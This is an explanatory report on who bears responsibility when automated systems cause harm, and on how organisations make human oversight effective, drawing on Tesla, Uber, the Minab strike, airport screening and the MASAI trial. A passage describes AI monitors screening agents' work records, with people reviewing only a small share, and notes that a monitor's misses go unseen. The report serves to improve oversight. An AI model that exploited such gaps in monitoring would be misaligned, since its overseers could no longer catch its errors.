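A Florida jury had to divide the fault for another crash between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

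In August 2025 the jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee and one-third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). About $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct and do not depend on its percentage of fault.

Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' case depended partly on what Tesla had led drivers to expect. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a pretrial ruling mentioned a 2016 Tesla video stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. A company that presents the driver as a legal formality is in a weak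 position to argue later that it relied on the driver for safety.

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. Business groups also object that the verdict would require carmakers to fit features that are not industry standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and the groups' brief as dated 9 July.

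The punitive award is the part of the verdict most vulnerable to challenge, but the division of fault is sensible even if the award is overturned. McGee and Vasquez both stopped watching a machine they had a duty to watch. The Florida jury could hold McGee mainly responsible and still make the company pay for its part, whereas the criminal court in Arizona had only Vasquez before it.

### The school in Minab

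Far less is certain about a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, that killed many children on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on the country. The US military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

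The explanations for the strike come from officials who spoke to journalists. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, and that the strike had killed at least 123 children. Erfan (2026) summarises that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the role of AI, which is only one of the causes he lists. Newsweek describes reports that the military ignored warnings.

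The AI in question is Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

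Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. If the military gave Maven old images, the software could have worked as designed and still presented a school as a military target. Palantir's responsibility would then depend on unpublished details, such as whether the screen showed how old the images were.

Knowing that a human made the final decision isn't enough to establish who is answerable either. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If 20 teams had shared the checking equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, when they had more time, so this average doesn't show that anyone rushed the decision about the school. Investigators would need to find out who made that decision, what that person saw and how long they had.

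### Knowledge, control, time and benefit

These cases suggest that a party's share of responsibility should grow with how much it knew about the danger, how much it could do about it, how long it had to act and how much it stood to gain from the risk. This rule applies to Tempe as follows.

| | Knowledge | Control | Time | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Knew the phone rule and that pedestrians crossed anywhere | Could watch, brake and steer | Seconds to brake, but the whole trip to put the phone away | A wage, which WIRED puts at $20 to $24 an hour for operators |
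| Uber | Had caught 18 operators using phones, and received a warning five days earlier | Could restore the second operator and Volvo's braking, and check the recordings | Months | More test miles in a race with its rivals |
| Arizona | Knew that companies were testing unfinished systems | Could require a safety plan before allowing tests | More than two years | Jobs and investment |

By this standard, Uber bears the largest share of responsibility. It knew more than Vasquez about how often operators broke the rule, and it could have prevented the death in several ways that did not depend on anyone's attention. Vasquez still bears a real share because she could have stopped looking down at any point that evening, even though she had only seconds to save Herzberg. The agent in the Austin school bus case might bear less responsibility than Vasquez, depending on how clear the picture was and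 how long the agent had to answer.

Of the four factors, knowledge, control and time help determine who is to blame, while benefit mainly helps determine who should pay. A shareholder who had never heard of the test programme did nothing wrong, but it is fair that compensation comes out of the company's profits rather than an operator's wages.

Knowledge has to include what a party should have found out. Otherwise a company could reduce its blame by leaving its recordings unwatched and so knowing less about its operators. The rule also can't produce exact percentages, so two juries could accept everything in the table and still divide the fault differently.

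### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

One objection to spreading responsibility is that it leaves nobody accountable. Each party can point to the others, and an investigation can list many causes without anyone losing a job. The Tempe case lends this objection some support. The NTSB attributed the crash to an operator, a company, a pedestrian and a state, but prosecutors charged only the operator. In the Minab case, officials have described a series of failures without publicly naming anyone responsible.

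The objection rests partly on the mistaken idea that blame is a fixed amount. Shares of compensation have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for Tesla means a smaller one for McGee. But blaming one person more doesn't mean blaming another less. If two managers both know that a brake is faulty and keep quiet, neither is only half to blame because the other kept quiet too. Holding Uber's managers responsible would not have required prosecutors to let Vasquez off.

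The practical part of the objection is harder to answer, because people easily neglect a duty that everyone shares. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it, and that they ensure access to records and an independent review when something goes wrong. An organisation could go further and name one senior person who must approve the whole arrangement before it starts. At Uber, that person would have had to sign a statement that it was safe enough to rely on one operator, with Volvo's automatic braking off and nobody checking the recordings.

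That person, too, could become a moral crumple zone if the company gave them the title but no budget and no power to stop the tests. The arrangement works only if they can keep the cars off the road by refusing to sign.

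## What makes human oversight more effective?

Whether an overseer can prevent harm depends largely on how an organisation sets up the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions. Causal power means they can change what the system does or its effects. Epistemic access means they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Self-control means they can decide on that action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Fitting intentions means they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

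An employer or designer can supply each condition or take it away.

| Condition | What supplies it | What takes it away |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A working stop button, or an override that takes effect before the decision does | A broken button, or an override that everyone ignores |
| Epistemic access | Practice on past failures, and readable records of what the system did | A few seconds per case, or a score with nothing to check it against |
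| Self-control | Varied work, breaks and reasonable hours | Long, uneventful watches, or a tired overseer |
| Fitting intentions | A clear duty to reduce risk | A second job with conflicting goals, such as hiring only the highest scorers |

The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an employer that removes one of them weakens its own case for blaming the overseer. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash and less causally connected to it.

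Some measures support one condition for effective oversight and undermine another. Overseers who must explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let a bad output through to avoid the paperwork. An employer could reduce this problem by also asking them to explain a random sample of their approvals.

### Planting known errors

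Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. This method is known as threat image projection. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

The fake threats give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. They also make threats seem more common, which should counteract people's tendency to report fewer targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment with 81 students, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind and 20% were of another. The planted targets raised detection of real targets of the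 first kind from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the second kind rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that this happens because people look more at items that resemble the targets they have often seen in tests. Overseers may therefore get better at finding the errors their employer thought to plant but improve little at finding others. However, the letters in these experiments shared few features, and real weapons or software faults may resemble each other more.

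Planted errors also help measure performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Scoring a screener with a reliability of 0.7 takes about 100 fake threats. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Reaching 0.9 would therefore take about 390 fake threats, and because 2.9% of bags at this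 airport contained one, a screener would have to inspect more than 13,000 bags.

The fakes also have to be convincing, or screeners could learn to spot them instead of real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34% to be visibly artificial or to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

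An organisation that plants errors in an AI system's output must also remove each one before it affects a patient or applicant, and it may find that its reviewers perform poorly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ratings, so they were 4.4 times as likely to reject a wrong rating as a correct one. By the rule in the section on human reviewers, reviewers with this ability who reversed every output they rejected would improve a yes-or-no system only if it was less than about 81% accurate.

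### Shorter turns and regular practice

Employers can also limit how long each person watches. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners moved between four positions about every 20 minutes, so they looked at X-ray images for only part of their shift. Even 20 minutes may sometimes be too long. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

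Rotation suits baggage screening because each bag is a separate case, and the checkpoint has other jobs for people to move to. It suits a chemical plant less well, because each new operator has to work out what the process has been doing. The plant could overlap the outgoing and incoming operators' turns, but would have to pay both for that time.

Organisations can also hand the task back to people at intervals so that they keep their skills. This reduces accuracy if the machine is better at the task. If a tool is right in 95% of cases and an unaided employee in 85%, having the employee handle 50 of every 1,000 cases alone would add about five errors on average. Practising on old cases with known answers instead would avoid these errors and show the employee what they missed.

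There is little direct evidence on how much practice people need, and the colonoscopy studies did not test a planned programme with feedback. Practice should also include the system's failures, since the EDPS reports that direct exposure to them in training can reduce automation bias.

### Judging first, then seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. A reviewer who makes a judgment before seeing the score can compare the two. This arrangement helped the most in Green and Chen's second experiment, although people didn't learn when to rely on the score. It also takes time, and Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept systems that make them think first.

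Explanations have more mixed effects. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often. Other research it cites found that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. An explanation probably helps most if checking it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. For example, a note that an applicant has no driving licence is easy to check against the application, while a list of twelve weighted factors may look convincing but be hard to check.

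A system can also show how uncertain it is. With conformal prediction, it offers a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. Sterz and colleagues report that on some tasks, people choosing from such a set were more accurate than people free to choose any answer.

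The method directs people's effort to the doubtful cases, but they never see a case where the system offers a single wrong answer. If they can only choose from the set of answers offered, they also can't correct a set that omits the right one. If the sets are designed to include the right answer 95% of the time, about 50 of every 1,000 could omit it, and more if new cases differ from those the designers used to set up the method.

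### Fewer approvals and a second check

An AI agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions gives its user more time to review each request. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them irreversible, and the user has an hour for reviewing. The user would have less than four seconds per action to check all of them, but three minutes per action to check only those 20. This should reduce approval fatigue, though it hasn't been tested much directly.

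Someone has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, which can be hard. An agent can delete a draft email harmlessly but can't reliably recall one it has sent. A hundred small edits may each be reversible but together take a week to undo. The user would also miss errors like the one in the fruit-fly analysis, where the agent used the wrong method but did nothing irreversible, so someone still has to examine a sample of the finished work.

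A second reviewer helps more if the two people work independently. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, where the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel check, where neither knows what the other decided. The parallel check prevents the first judgment from influencing the second. Becker and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether having two people helps find more of the rare targets.

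The benefit can also be small relative to the effort. According to a meta-analysis that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, having two radiologists read each mammogram instead of one finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Finding one more cancer therefore takes about 2,300 extra readings. European screening programmes accept the extra work because a missed cancer can kill.

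An automated monitor can check far more than a second person can, and it doesn't get tired. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work a week. People review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them. If the monitor fails to flag something harmful, those reviewers won't see it. A company can look for such misses by having people read some unflagged records and by planting errors to test the monitor.

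### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a trial in Sweden, used AI to decide which mammograms were worth a second human reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the image before turning the marks on. The radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

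The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

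| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and it met that standard. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the trial did not establish that the method reduces interval cancers in general.

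The method probably worked mainly because the score was good at separating mammograms that needed attention from those that didn't. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found had a score of 10. Suppose 1,000 mammograms contain five cancers, and 90% of the cancers are in the 100 mammograms with the highest scores. That group has one cancer in every 22 mammograms, while the other 900 have one in 1,800. A second reading of the 900 would rarely find anything, so the hospital loses little by dropping it.

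The score also indicated how common cancer was likely to be in the images being read. Hernström and colleagues intended this to make radiologists quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk images and slower in low-risk ones. Most overseers have to apply a single threshold to every case, but these radiologists could adjust theirs to each case's risk. The marks then gave them a chance to catch anything they had overlooked.

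The radiologists also remained free to disagree. Their instructions were to call back women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. Most had years of experience, and the trial allowed only those with more than two years to read alone. They also learned from follow-up tests whether the women they had called back had cancer, feedback that few overseers get.

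The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI. It used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that calls back few women, so other programmes may get different results. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies that used AI differently and found only 4% to 5% more cancers.

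It is also unclear how much the extra detection will help patients. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would presumably have caused harm later, and finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused any. Detected low-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100, though low-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue stayed at three.

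The method's main weakness is that a cancer with a low score gets only one human reading, from someone who knows that the AI rated it low-risk. If the AI consistently underrated one kind of cancer, both safeguards would weaken. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, while those in the standard group found 40. That difference could easily be chance, but a hospital using the method should track it.

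### Measures that need no watcher

Some measures, such as limiting a machine's permissions, prevent harm without relying on anyone's attention. For example, an agent that summarises a company's contracts can be allowed to read them but not to change, delete or send them, so nobody has to notice an attempted deletion. But an agent with fewer permissions can do less, and users may grant it broad access just to stop its requests for approval.

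A safe stop puts the machine in a harmless state when something goes wrong. The EDPS says that systems should halt or change their behaviour in conditions they can't handle. It also warns organisations not to assume that systems will do so, because a system may not detect those conditions or may have no way to hand over control. Designers can make a safe stop more dependable by basing it on simple measurements from a separate sensor. For example, a crane could stop whenever someone steps into the area below it, even if its main software classifies the person as a shadow.

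Reversible actions leave time to correct mistakes. A payment system could hold transfers for a day, and an agent could move files to a recycling folder for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. This works only if somebody notices the mistake before the transfer goes through or the file is permanently deleted.

These measures should replace a human check when the designer can specify the dangerous action in advance, especially if harm would come faster than a person could react or if a person would have to approve hundreds of routine actions. A person is still useful when the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. No permission setting can determine whether a child is safe at home or whether a rejected applicant deserves another look. Many systems need both. Gaube and colleagues place human oversight within a wider system of risk management because oversight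 can't address every risk.

### Time, authority and measurement

Even in a well-designed system, effective oversight depends on employers letting people use their power to intervene. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different amounts of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

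An employer shouldn't penalise someone for stopping a machine just because the stop turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose stopping a crane costs a port €1,000 and a missed fault does €50,000 of damage. The operator should stop the crane whenever she thinks the chance of a fault is above 2%. If she stops it in 50 cases where the chance is just above 2%, about 49 of the stops will turn out to be unnecessary, but all 50 will have been the right decision. A manager who counted those 49 as mistakes would teach her to wait too long.

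Employers also need to measure whether reviewers still detect errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each AI-written output, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. If reviewers find 40 defects and users later find another 10, the reviewers caught at most 80%. The true share may be much lower because other defects may remain undiscovered. Planted errors help the company estimate this share because it knows exactly how many there are.

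If reviewers miss most of the errors planted to test them, the company can give them more time or better information and test them again. If they still miss most of the errors, the company should limit what the system can do or stop relying on the review.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make about human oversight. The table pairs each with a practical check.

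| Mistaken assumption | A way to check |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Try it in other conditions |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Give it unusual cases and count the handovers |
| Its output doesn't influence human judgment | Compare people's judgments with and without it |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Find out what the person changes, and why |
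| Overseers have the authority to decide | Ask what happened to the last person who overrode the system |
| People and machines work better together | Compare the pair with each alone |
| Overseers have a workable way to override | Time an override from start to finish |
| Explanations improve oversight | Count the errors people catch with and without them |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Measure the system's errors before anyone corrects them |
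| Overseers know what to do | Watch them handle a practice case |
| Overseers are able to do it | Plant errors late in a shift |
| Overseers have fitting intentions | Look at the targets they have to meet |

The EDPS illustrates its list with known failures, so the list doesn't show how common each mistake is, but it helps identify problems that a better screen or more training wouldn't solve. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones. Many sent them out without a proper review because management wanted volume more than accuracy, and even a perfect override button wouldn't have removed that pressure.
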